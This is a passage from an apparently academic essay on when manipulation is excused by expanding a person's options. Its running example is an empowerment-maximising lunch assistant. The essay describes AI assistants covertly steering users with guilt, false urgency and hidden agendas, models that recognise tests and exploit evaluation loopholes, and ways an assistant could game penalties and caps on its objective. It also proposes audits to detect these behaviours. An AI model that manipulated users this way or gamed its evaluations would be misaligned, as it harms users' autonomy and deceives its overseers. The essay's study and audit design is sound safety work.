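*Manipulation in Work and Play* (Parmer, 2024) distinguishes exceptions, which outweigh a wrong, from exemptions, which undercut it. The bomb would be an exception and the feint an exemption. The teacher can't plausibly claim an exemption, because the student had no reason to expect a lie about enrolment, whereas footballers expect feints and use them. So the teacher has to show that the gain outweighs the wrong, and explain why telling the student about the jobs wouldn't have been enough.

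In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, Cohen rejects the presumption itself. He argues that manipulation isn't even a pro tanto wrong, because no wrong-making feature, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. He may be right about manipulation in general, but this doesn't help the teacher, because a judge has to assess the particular case, and the student's case involves deception.

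### Less free now, freer later

If manipulation were wrong only because it harms people, the teacher would have done nothing wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that few people, if any, defend this view. A nudge that benefits people may still manipulate them wrongfully.

Many more people think manipulation is wrong because it undermines autonomy. Someone who thinks it is wrong only when it does so can conclude that the teacher did nothing wrong. The encyclopedia tests this idea with another story about Tonya. She has decided to leave an abusive partner but feels tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into keeping her resolution. Few people would condemn him, but most would rather he had found an honest way to help her. That suggests his manipulation was still wrong to some degree, even though she gained autonomy.

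A defender of the autonomy account can say that Irving lowered Tonya's autonomy for a while but raised it overall. An honest way would have been better because of the temporary loss, but he wasn't wrong on balance because of the overall gain. This is a better answer than denying that anything wrong remains.

This answer fits Tonya's case better than the student's. Irving protected a decision Tonya had already made, whereas the teacher replaced the student's preference with another. The answer also allows one person to reduce another's autonomy now in order to increase it later. People who see respect for autonomy as a limit on how they may treat someone will reject that trade-off. A man who reads a friend's diary to find out who else has been reading it hasn't respected her privacy, even if he stops the other readers.

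If the guilty messages get Ines into the lessons, an empowerment-motivated assistant counts her new skill as a gain and her loss of autonomy as zero. Designers who want to argue that she gained more autonomy than she lost would have to estimate the loss some other way.

Sarah Buss (2005) doubts that autonomy has much to do with the wrong of manipulation. She argues that manipulators don't take the choice away and usually rely on the other person to make it. She adds that an autonomous person wouldn't rationally reject all manipulation, because much of it is benign and some is valuable. Her main example is cultivating romantic love.

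The encyclopedia offers two replies. The first is that false beliefs make it harder for people to reach ends they have chosen, even if their values and reasoning stay intact, and this is some kind of loss of autonomy. The second is that the manipulation an autonomous person would welcome may not be the wrongful kind. The first reply fits the student well, because she made her own choice but falsely believed she had only minutes to decide. In romance, both people usually do some of the charming, but Ines can't charm the assistant back.

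Buss's argument also helps the designers less than it seems to. If the wrong in manipulation has little to do with autonomy, then giving someone more autonomy later doesn't make up for it.

### Someone else's end

On Massimo Renzo's account, a gain in options is less of an excuse. He objects that manipulators use a person's own reasoning for the manipulators' ends. The teacher needed the student to reason, since the student's hurry to sign up was a sensible response to what she believed. Renzo's objection also applies to manipulating someone for their own good. "I am still imposing my end on you", he writes, and the end in this case is that you get what you want.

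One reply is that every adviser has ends of their own. A teacher who honestly lists the jobs that statistics leads to also wants the student to enrol. Having plans for someone can't be what makes manipulation wrong, so the wrong must lie in how the manipulator pursues them. Renzo could accept this, since he objects that the manipulator doesn't treat the other person as free to choose whether and how to pursue their ends. Still, pushing Tonya towards an end she has already adopted seems a smaller wrong than using her for a stranger's plan.

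Ines's assistant doesn't have even that excuse. If it maximises effective empowerment, its goal is a wider range of lunches, which Ines never adopted as a goal and may not want.

Sophie Gibert (2023) denies that manipulation is wrong in itself. On what she calls the Reductive View, it is wrong only when it infringes some other right, specifically a right against interference. Her examples include a saleswoman who shows a customer the suits first so that the ties seem cheap afterwards, and a basketball player who taunts a cautious opponent into taking bad risks. Both make someone reason worse, but Gibert thinks neither wrongs anybody. In her abstract, reproduced on the German website Soziopolis, she writes that these rights are sometimes called "autonomy rights" but aren't rights against being prevented from acting autonomously.

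The judge must then name the right that the teacher infringed. One of Gibert's own cases suggests that it is the right not to be misled. Molly and Sue are both interested in Tom, who isn't tall. Hoping he will give up on Sue, Molly truthfully tells him that Sue has only ever dated tall men. Gibert says that Molly violated this right of Tom's. The teacher misled the student more directly, so on this view too the teacher needs an excuse.

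The messages that appeal to Ines's guilt are harder to classify, because the assistant might send them without saying anything false. Patricia Greenspan's suggestion that immoral manipulation violates the terms of a relationship may help. Ines installed the app for help with lunch, and she didn't agree to let it influence her through guilt.

Parmer objects that Gibert introduces the right not to be misled without a general theory of what rights against interference people have. He thinks it would be very hard to develop such a theory that forbids misleading people but permits manipulating them, as Gibert's view requires. He adds that people constantly complain of manipulation as such, and that Gibert needs to explain why so many of them are mistaken.

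Parmer and Gibert also disagree about a negotiator who gets a hostage taker to surrender by playing on his fragile masculinity. Gibert points out that nobody owes the hostage taker an apology, and infers that the manipulation wasn't even pro tanto wrong. Parmer answers that nobody owes him an apology for locking him up either, although locking people up is normally wrong. Unlike the student, the hostage taker has forfeited a right. If she finds out that the rival for her place was imaginary, the teacher owes her an apology, even if she is grateful for the job.

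### When more options are no gain

All these arguments assume that the person gained something. That seems a safe assumption, because anyone who dislikes a new option can ignore it. The forum post *Harmful Options* states this intuition in terms of rational agents, who should never do worse with more options, since they can always keep doing what they did before.

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin argues in "Is More Choice Better than Less?" that the assumption is false. Pomona College's course notes on the article, *Dworkin on Choice*, state the view he attacks in much the same words as the post. Another set of the college's notes describes one of his cases. Because tests can now show that a fetus has a condition such as Down's syndrome, and the law lets parents end the pregnancy, having a child with the condition has become more a matter of choice. Parents who would have welcomed the child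 anyway now have to decide, and other people can ask them why they went ahead. They can refuse the test, but they may have to defend that too, because people now think the outcome is up to them.

The same thing can happen with lunch, though very little is at stake. Once Ines can cook, a friend may ask why she still pays for soup. Goal-attainment power accounts for one drawback of having more options, which is that people choose among them less reliably. None of the three measures includes the burden of having to justify a choice.

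Some people have deliberately given up options. Imagine a man who has turned down a promotion abroad, bought a house near his sister's children and stopped reading job adverts. An assistant could widen his options by making him uneasy about having settled. If it succeeded, he would have more jobs to choose from but would lose part of the life he had chosen. The designers couldn't justify the manipulation by pointing to his extra options, because from his point of view gaining them was a harm.

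Ines may be in a similar position. Suppose she would rate the soup 8 out of 10 and each of the other lunches 6. Her lunches now average 7.7. If a streak gets her to choose evenly among the four places, her effective empowerment rises, but her average falls to 6.5. If she also values the routine itself, perhaps because the cook knows her order, she loses more than the ratings show.

In *Evaluating Manipulation*, Sunstein (2025) gives two separate reasons for thinking manipulation wrong. Manipulation insults people's dignity and deprives them of agency, and it replaces the choices of people who probably know their own lives best with the choices of outsiders who probably lack critical information. The second reason is a particular problem for an empowerment-motivated assistant, because its designers set out to help people without learning their goals. That is a respectable aim as long as the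 assistant only adds options. But anyone who excuses a manipulative push by its benefit has to know that it benefited this particular person, and the assistant is designed to work without that knowledge.

The assistant can be paternalistic even if it has no view of her goals. Under the definition in *Internal and External Paternalism*, someone can act paternalistically by interfering with another person's decision for that person's own good while being merely indifferent to that person's values.

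### Permission beforehand and thanks afterwards

The assistant could ask Ines whether she wants to be pushed. An older entry on paternalism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes the absence of consent in its definition. By that definition, if Ines has said "push me to try things", the pushes she asked for aren't paternalistic. A gain in options has to outweigh some objection to a push, but if she has agreed to the push, there may be no objection left to outweigh.

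Ines's permission covers only what she gave it for. "Push me to try things", said about lunch, probably covers the streak and a blunt reminder at noon. It doesn't cover a false deadline or remarks about her character, let alone reordering a list of job openings. She can, however, agree not to be told some details. Patients in a drug trial often agree not to be told whether they are taking the drug or a placebo, and Ines could agree to let the app reorder her lunch list on some days without telling her which. An assistant that scores higher when she varies her lunches gains from reading her words broadly, so anyone judging the assistant should read them narrowly.

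Ines may also change her mind. If she says "stop" after a week, she may have reconsidered, or she may be feeling the very reluctance she wanted help with. Ulysses settled this question in advance when he told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his orders until the ship had passed the Sirens. He named the danger and said when his instruction would lapse. If Ines has given no such instruction, the assistant should stop when she tells it to.

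How the assistant got her permission also matters. Medical ethicists often hold that a patient's consent is valid only if nobody manipulated the patient into giving it. By the same standard, her permission shouldn't count if it came from a box that the designers ticked for her, or from her answer to a question like "Ready to be less boring?"

Later approval is much weaker. The student's thanks count for something, because she has now taken the class and knows what it was worth to her. But the influence may also have produced the approval. Suppose that half of an assistant's pushes do people good, and that 90% of the people who benefit later say they are glad. If the pushes don't change people's standards, perhaps 20% of those who didn't benefit will also say they are glad, and someone's thanks then justify 82% confidence that the push did them good. If the pushes tend to win people over,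 that 20% might rise to 70%, and the same thanks justify only 56% confidence. A complaint would then be more informative than thanks, because someone who complains has only a 25% chance of having benefited.

The thanks count for more if the person knows how the push worked and can explain the benefit in terms of something she already cared about. It also helps to ask the people who dropped the class or deleted the app, who are easy to overlook once they have left. Even sincere thanks may apply only to the result. The student can be glad she took statistics and still think the teacher shouldn't have lied.

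### When a judge could accept the excuse

The first condition, that no open method would have worked, is easy to misapply. If the teacher describes the jobs, and the student understands and still prefers pottery, the open method has worked, even if the teacher dislikes the result. An open method fails when something keeps the person from weighing what she hears, as when Tonya is frightened and exhausted and her partner keeps ringing. The influencer should also have tried an open method, or have good grounds for thinking it useless. A lunch assistant can hardly ever meet this condition, because it can easily send Ines an honest message today and another next month.

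The gain must be a gain by the standards the person held before the push. A judge should be able to say, without mentioning bits, what the person can now do that she couldn't do before, and why she would care. If she has already refused the push, or has deliberately closed the option it would reopen, only something like an emergency could justify overriding her.

The gain in options should also be large enough to outweigh the wrong, judged by what the influencer could have known at the time. If a teacher lies to ten students and one of them goes on to a successful career, her success doesn't justify lying to the other nine, and it may not justify lying to her.

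Finally, the influencer should use the mildest means that will work, stop once it has worked, and tell the person afterwards. Telling her lets her object and decide how far to trust the influencer next time. It also discourages casual use of the excuse, since few people like admitting to manipulation. The teacher's lie fails the first condition, because nobody had told the student about the jobs. Irving could meet every condition if calm conversation had already failed to keep Tonya from going back, and if he told her the next day what he had done.

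## How to test an assistant and change its objective

Ines sees one list and a few messages a day, so she can't tell where she would have eaten without them. The company that runs the assistant can find out by treating similar users differently and comparing what they do. If the results are bad, it can change the assistant's objective.

### A trial with 1,000 users in each arm

Suppose the company picks 3,000 users with settled habits like Ines's and splits them at random into three equal groups. For a month, the first group sees a list with the usual place at the bottom and no explanation. The second group sees the same list under a line that reads "We put your usual place last because our software scores higher when you vary your lunches." The third group keeps the old list. The company then counts the people in each group who tried a place new to them.

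| Group | Tried a new place | Extra, compared with no nudge |
|---|---|---|
| No nudge | 120 | |
| Disclosed nudge | 270 | 150 |
| Hidden nudge | 300 | 180 |

The hidden nudge moved 180 people. Disclosure brought that down by 30, so one sixth of the effect depended on concealment.

That fraction is less certain than it looks. With 1,000 people in each group, the true difference between the hidden and disclosed nudges could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 70 people. The nudge's total effect is much more certain, at between 145 and 215 people. The company would need about 3,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the two nudges of the estimated size. A company could therefore run a small trial, fail to detect the difference, and report that disclosure made no difference.

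Thirty is also a net figure. Disclosure might have put 50 people off and made 20 others go along because they didn't want to seem stuck in their ways.

The 270 include everyone who read the line, gave it little thought and tapped the top name anyway, so we can't conclude that the remaining 150 people understood the nudge and went along with it for good reasons. People can follow a nudge out of inertia even when they know about it, so disclosing the nudge needn't weaken it.

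The company can check by varying how good the reason for the nudge is. Before the trial, it asks everyone what they want from lunch. It then splits the disclosed group into two halves of 500, and puts a place that fits their answers at the top for one half and a place that doesn't fit for the other. Without a nudge, about 60 people in each half would have tried somewhere new. If the nudge works by pointing out good lunches, that number might rise to 200 in the half with the good fit and 70 in the other. If people just take whatever is on top, it might rise to 135 in each. Both cases total 270, so the company can't tell from the original trial which one is happening.

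If the halves were equal, we wouldn't know whether people were saving effort or trusting the app's judgment. Either way, the list would not have helped them tell a suitable lunch from an unsuitable one.

Another group could see the places in the old order, with a short note on each one's food, price and queue. If 160 people in this group tried somewhere new, the notes would account for 40 extra visits, and the other 110 extra visits in the disclosed group would probably be due to the order of the names. If the notes worked nearly as well as the nudge, the company would have little reason to keep it.

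None of this shows whether the nudge influenced Ines. The trial tests the practice, so to assess one user's complaint, we still have to ask separately what she knew, which reasons she had and whether the assistant exploited a weakness.

### Choosing the comparison and telling people the aim

A comparison with no nudge is hard to arrange. If the old list puts the places Ines visits most at the top, part of the 180 comes from removing a push towards soup. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) approximates having no recommender with one that chooses at random, and calls the changes people undergo with it "natural preference shifts". For lunch, the company could compare the nudge with both a shuffled list and a list sorted by distance. If the nudge's effect differs greatly between them, it should publish both figures.

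The same paper proposes predicting shifts in users' preferences. A model trained on records of past interactions did this almost as well as a model that was given the true rules by which the preferences changed. A company could use such predictions to decide which nudges to test, but they can't replace the trial, because nobody knows those rules for real people.

The disclosure has to state the real aim in neutral words. "We reorder your list to help you discover new places" would leave out the score, while a warning that the app is manipulative might put people off for reasons unrelated to their choice of lunch. Someone who has read the objective and the logs should write the disclosure.

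Smith and colleagues' study of a chatbot with a hidden agenda also used a procedure that suits an audit. The researchers asked participants what they thought the assistant was trying to achieve. Participants also rated the advice for accuracy, balance, bias and helpfulness, and said whether they planned to act on it. The researchers then revealed the hidden incentive and asked the five questions about the advice again. An auditor could do this with Ines after a month. If she thinks the app is looking for lunches she will like, and changes her plans when she learns otherwise, the concealment mattered to her. Some people change their answers just because they are asked twice, so another group should answer twice without learning anything in between.

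A test should count how often users notice an influence separately from how often they yield to it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which each participant saw 28 messages from an assistant, 10 of them scripted "dark patterns", meaning designs that steer people against their own interests. The researchers recorded whether participants recognised a suspicious message and whether they followed any recommendation that came with it. They left the questionnaires on trust in AI until afterwards to avoid putting people on their guard. The other 18 messages would let an auditor count false alarms, which matter because a user who suspects every message is no better at telling manipulative messages from the rest than one who suspects none.

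The assistant shouldn't know which group a user is in. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the second *International AI Safety Report* that AI models now distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations more often. An assistant that can read the line above its list could behave better whenever the line is there, so the app should add the line after the assistant has ordered the list. The auditor should also study ordinary users as well as a laboratory copy.

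The trial is itself a small manipulation of the 1,000 people in the hidden group. The company can ask users beforehand to agree to random changes that it will explain later, and then explain them. Deception experiments at Google DeepMind and elsewhere end with a debriefing, and one included a compulsory quiz to check that participants had understood the debriefing.

### The off switch and the months afterwards

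One tap should turn off the nudge everywhere. If Ines turns off suggestions and the assistant begins sending notifications instead, the off switch hasn't worked. The auditor should also check what the app does when someone tries to turn suggestions off, given how companion apps respond when users say goodbye.

Companies often cite the share of users who leave a feature on. To find out how much of that share is due to the default, a company could start half of its users with nudges on and half with nudges off, and show everyone the same notice about the setting. If 92% of the first group keep nudges on and 11% of the second group turn them on, the default explains most of the 92%. Asking every user to choose before the app opens would give a more useful figure, though tired users may still tap the bigger button.

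After the month ends, the company should stop the nudge and keep watching all the groups, including the one it never nudged, because people's tastes also change on their own. If the 300 fall back to about 120, the nudge had little lasting effect. If they stay near 300, the auditor has to ask people why they now eat where they do and check whether the reasons they give are true, since people may stick with a new lunch out of shame about the old one rather than because they like the new one.

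The results should include people who deleted the app. If 100 nudged users leave and only 40 leave from an equally large group that wasn't nudged, a survey of the remaining users will make the nudge look better than it is.

### What researchers have measured

No published trial matches this one, but three large studies measured parts of it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model uses manipulative techniques separately from how well they work. It tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India.

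Participants gave an opinion from 0 to 100 on a public policy, on how to divide an investment, or on which of two invented food supplements to take. They then either discussed the subject with the model for at least five exchanges or read a set of cards, both of which favoured one side. In one version, the researchers told the model to use particular manipulative cues to pursue a covert goal. In another, they gave it the covert goal but told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation. Afterwards participants gave their opinion again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

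The researchers counted eight kinds of cue, including appeals to guilt and fear, pressure to conform, and false urgency, but only in the conversations about policy. In those conversations, 30.3% of replies contained at least one cue when the model had instructions to manipulate, and 8.8% did when it had only the goal. If the cues in the goal-only condition were spread at random across replies, a person who received five replies would have about a 37% chance of seeing at least one.

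More cues often didn't produce more change. On policy, both versions of the model moved people more than the cards did on three of the four measures, with no significant difference between the versions. On investments, the manipulative version strengthened more people's existing leanings, but it was no better at reversing opinions or getting people to commit money. On supplements, the manipulative version reversed more opinions than the goal-only version or the cards, and the goal-only version strengthened fewer people's leanings than the cards did. Conversations in which the model used guilt or fear tended to end with less change, and those in which it maligned other people or raised doubts about a person's surroundings tended to end with more. These are correlations, not corrected for the number of comparisons, and a model may use guilt because someone is already resisting.

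An audit of Ines's assistant therefore needs to count both visits to new places and cues. Counting only visits would miss guilt-inducing messages that don't lead to a visit but still hurt, and counting only cues would miss case A, where the assistant writes nothing.

The study also shows how much the baseline matters. The cards worked unusually well for supplements, which may partly explain why the model looked weak there. Effects also differed between India and the two Western countries in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a company shouldn't assume that results from lunch-goers in one city hold in another.

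Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people imaginary decisions about purchases or about emotional problems such as conflicts. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, talked to one of three assistants and rated them again. One assistant tried to help, one secretly aimed to steer people to a harmful option, and one had the same kind of aim plus a list of established psychological tactics.

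| | Helpful assistant | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a harmful option, purchases | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Switched to a harmful option, emotional problems | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Found the assistant helpful, purchases | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Found the assistant helpful, emotional problems | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |
| Mentioned signs of a hidden motive, purchases | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
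| Mentioned signs of a hidden motive, emotional problems | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

The paper's abstract gives purchase rates of 35.8% without the hidden aim and 62.3% with it, but its results section gives 28.3% and 61.4%. The hidden aim added either 26.5 or 33.1 percentage points, a large increase either way.

The list of tactics added almost nothing to the harm, so a hidden objective may be enough to cause it. Designers therefore can't assume their assistant is harmless because they never programmed a "rut" message. Most people found the steering assistants helpful, and on emotional problems the assistant with a hidden aim did as well as the honest one. Few people mentioned a hidden motive, but the researchers hadn't asked about one, so more may have suspected it. The decisions were imaginary and the aims harmful, so the figures are a poor guide to how many people would be swayed by a push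 towards new lunches.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million ordinary conversations with the assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Language models classified the conversations, so no researcher had to read users' messages. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude.

They define an interaction as disempowering if it makes someone's beliefs less accurate, their value judgments less their own, or their actions less in line with their values. This definition doesn't involve bits. They distinguish disempowerment from merely changing someone's behaviour, which most technology does, and from losing a skill. On their view, a person who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is not disempowered. Deferring to someone isn't enough to count as disempowerment either.

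Ines could gain more than one bit of effective empowerment and still be disempowered in this sense, if the messages made her despise a routine she values. The cooking lessons would change her behaviour without disempowering her. This definition is a better guide than the score the assistant maximises to what an auditor should ask after the month ends.

About 0.076% of the conversations had severe potential to distort someone's view of reality, for instance because the assistant confirmed a delusion. Signs that people had actually adopted distorted beliefs appeared in 0.048%, and signs of actions they later regretted, or similar, in 0.018%. The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret something rarely return to the chat to say so. Rates of moderate or severe potential ranged from about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle to under 1% in software development.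 The classifier's ratings were within one step of human raters' on a four-step scale over 95% of the time.

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential to disempower users received more thumbs-up ratings than average. If the developers of a lunch app measured success by ratings, they probably wouldn't find out that it was disempowering its users.

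None of these studies tested an assistant trained to empower people. Two gave instructions to ordinary language models, and one observed a general assistant. The closest test is still the coding experiment by Ellis and colleagues, which had 18 programmers and didn't measure whether their habits changed. Ellis and colleagues warn that training on human preferences can lead to manipulation and present empowerment as an alternative, but they didn't test whether their own assistant manipulates less. Heitzig and Potham promise to test their objective empirically in a companion paper.

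### Four changes to the objective

If the trial goes badly, the company can either police the assistant's messages or change what it rewards the assistant for. The table starts from an assistant that maximises effective empowerment and shows whether each change would remove its reason for a push or forbid the push. It includes a narrow and a broad version of the restriction on false beliefs.

| Change | A. Reordered list | B. Streak and "rut" messages | C. Suggestion with a reason | D. Cooking lessons | E. News of a fifth place |
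|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score what she could do | Yes | Yes | Yes, for places she knows | No | No |
| Penalise false beliefs about other people | No | Only false comparisons | No | No | No |
| Don't let her factual errors grow | If the order misleads her | If a message misleads her | If the stated reason isn't the real one | No | If the news is selective |
| Cap how far her preferences move | Only large effects | Only large effects | Only large effects | Possibly | Rarely |
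| Leave habits and tastes out of the plan | No | Mostly | Partly | No | No |

**Scoring what Ines could do** means replacing effective empowerment with strict empowerment or goal-attainment power. Her daily soup then no longer lowers the assistant's score, so the reason for cases A and B disappears. Some welcome help disappears too. If she wants to be more adventurous and asks for a streak, an assistant that maximises strict empowerment would not score higher for running one. An assistant scored on goal-attainment power would score higher for helping with a habit that gets in her way when she wants noodles.

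An assistant could still raise the score by adding choices nobody cares about, such as the colour of the box, or by making Ines feel guilty until she enrols in the cooking class. It could also exploit the way engineers estimate the score. Ellis and colleagues note that strict empowerment is hard to compute, because it requires a search over whole sequences of actions and a measure of information that is also difficult to calculate. Engineers may therefore infer what people could do from what they have done. If the estimate counts the fifth place as an option only after Ines has been there, the assistant can raise the score by getting her there once, by whatever means.

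**Penalising false beliefs.** Heitzig and Potham suggest subtracting a penalty from the objective for the gap between what people believe about human behaviour and what the AI system's model predicts. The penalty is meant to discourage lies about what other people will do and to encourage the system to share its predictions. In the office kitchen, suppose the model predicts that each colleague will clean up 10% of the time, and the lie makes Ines believe the figure is 90%. The gap, measured as an information divergence, is about 2.5 bits, far more than the 0.32 bits she gains from a fifth lunch option. If the penalty and the gain have equal weight, the lie would therefore lower the assistant's score, counting only Ines.

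But telling the kitchen lie makes it true. If the model predicts how people will behave after hearing the lie, it predicts 90%, which matches their belief, so the penalty is zero. Heitzig and Potham recognise that some predictions change what they predict, and suggest that asking the model counterfactual questions might help. They also warn of "wishful thinking", in which training produces a convenient but inaccurate model. A penalty that compares people's beliefs with such a model's predictions would reward the assistant for spreading the model's errors.

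The penalty covers only beliefs about people, so it would not apply to the lie that a kitchen stops taking orders at ten. It would also discourage some kindness. If the model predicts that Ines's friend will probably cancel on Thursday, the assistant scores better by telling Ines, even if she would rather not hear it.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes a broader rule, that factual errors in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences must not grow. This would catch selective news, because if the assistant doesn't mention the new menu at Ines's usual place, her beliefs about the place become out of date. But because the rule applies to every such belief at every step, a cooking teacher who starts with a rough simplification and corrects it in the next lesson would break it. An assistant could also follow the rule while leaving every existing mistake uncorrected, including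 those that work in its favour.

Kanwal and Tran also limit the assistant's influence directly. They measure the gap between a person's expected preferences with the assistant and under a baseline, then cap both the gap at any moment and the sum of the gaps over time. If preferences are hard to observe, designers can compare choices instead.

For Ines, the gap is the sum of the differences in how often she goes to each place. Moving from 85% soup to an even split gives a gap of 1.2 (0.6 for the soup and 0.2 for each of the other three places). Moving to 70% soup and 10% for each of the others gives a gap of 0.3. A cap of 0.3 would therefore allow a reordered list that works moderately well but block one that works very well.

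A streak that opens a gap of 0.3 for ten lunches and then wears off uses 3 units of the budget. Cooking lessons that leave a gap of 0.1 for a year of 240 lunches use 24. A budget between the two would permit the streak and forbid the lessons, because it counts every day a change lasts, and good teaching aims at lasting change. Like Max Harms's penalty, the budget penalises counsel along with manipulation.

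Kanwal and Tran suggest choosing the baseline to suit the setting. In education it could be a human tutor, so there would be no penalty for lessons that changed Ines about as much as a good cooking teacher would have. They concede that a baseline of no intervention fails in cases such as addiction, where leaving someone alone isn't respectful. The distance measure, the budget and the baseline all remain open, so designers could choose them in their own favor. A company that chose a pushy lifestyle coach as its baseline, for example, could run the streak without penalty.

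An assistant could also exploit the formula, which compares average preferences. Suppose it tosses a coin, and on heads it talks Ines into going to the Korean place twice as often, while on tails it talks her out of going at all. It influences her either way, but her average preference across the two outcomes doesn't change. Kanwal and Tran also require that people endorse what happened to them, but that endorsement depends on the preferences they end up with, which a successful manipulation would have shaped.

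**Leaving habits and tastes out of the plan.** *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) defines "delicate" parts of the world as those that are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm deliberately, such as a person's political beliefs. The assistant gets no credit for anything it achieves by changing a delicate part, though it doesn't try to keep that part fixed.

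In Ines's case, the designers choose a default action, such as sending nothing, and estimate how her tastes would develop after it. They then score every possible message as though her tastes would follow that course whichever message is sent. A "rut" message that would actually raise her effective empowerment by 1.15 bits a day scores zero, because the whole gain comes from changing her tastes. The cooking lessons keep whatever value comes from the skill she learns. Unlike the cap, this method gives the assistant no reason to hold her back if she comes to love cooking.

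This change doesn't prevent case A, though. Suppose the assistant sets the list the evening before and her tastes don't change. With the soup at the bottom, ease favors the top place and habit favors the soup, so she might choose the soup 60% of the time, the top place 30% and the other two 5% each. Her effective empowerment is then 1.40 bits instead of 0.85. The change removes the assistant's incentive to alter her habits but not its incentive to exploit them, so it works better combined with a score based on what she could do.

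If the designers put her feelings on the delicate list, the two changes also remove the reward for the guilty enrolment, because the gain would reach the score only through her guilt. The drawback is that the assistant gets no credit for inspiring her. If a beautifully described dish makes her want to learn to cook for the first time, the skill she gains doesn't count, because it came through a new desire. The assistant would offer lessons to people who already wanted them and would have no reason to interest anyone else.

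Farquhar and colleagues set out conditions that a lunch app may not meet. The delicate part must be stable, meaning that accidental influence is unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable part to a puzzle box, which opens if someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. People's tastes may be less sturdy, and proving stability is an open problem. Experiments also can't generally establish the score beyond a single step. The company can observe what people do with and without a message, but it can't observe someone whose options changed because of the message while their tastes developed as if it had never arrived. It has to model that case, and a bad model would bring the incentive back.

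An assistant could also pursue its objective by influencing something the designers forgot to put on the list. If Ines's tastes are on it but her friend's are not, the assistant still has a reason to persuade the friend to eat somewhere else on Thursdays.

Changing the objective removes a motive but not the side effects, so the company has to run the trial again afterward. If the new assistant still moves 180 people when it hides what it is doing, the old objective may not have been the cause. The assistant may have learned from its training text that lists with surprises at the top get more taps, or the designers may have written the "rut" messages themselves.
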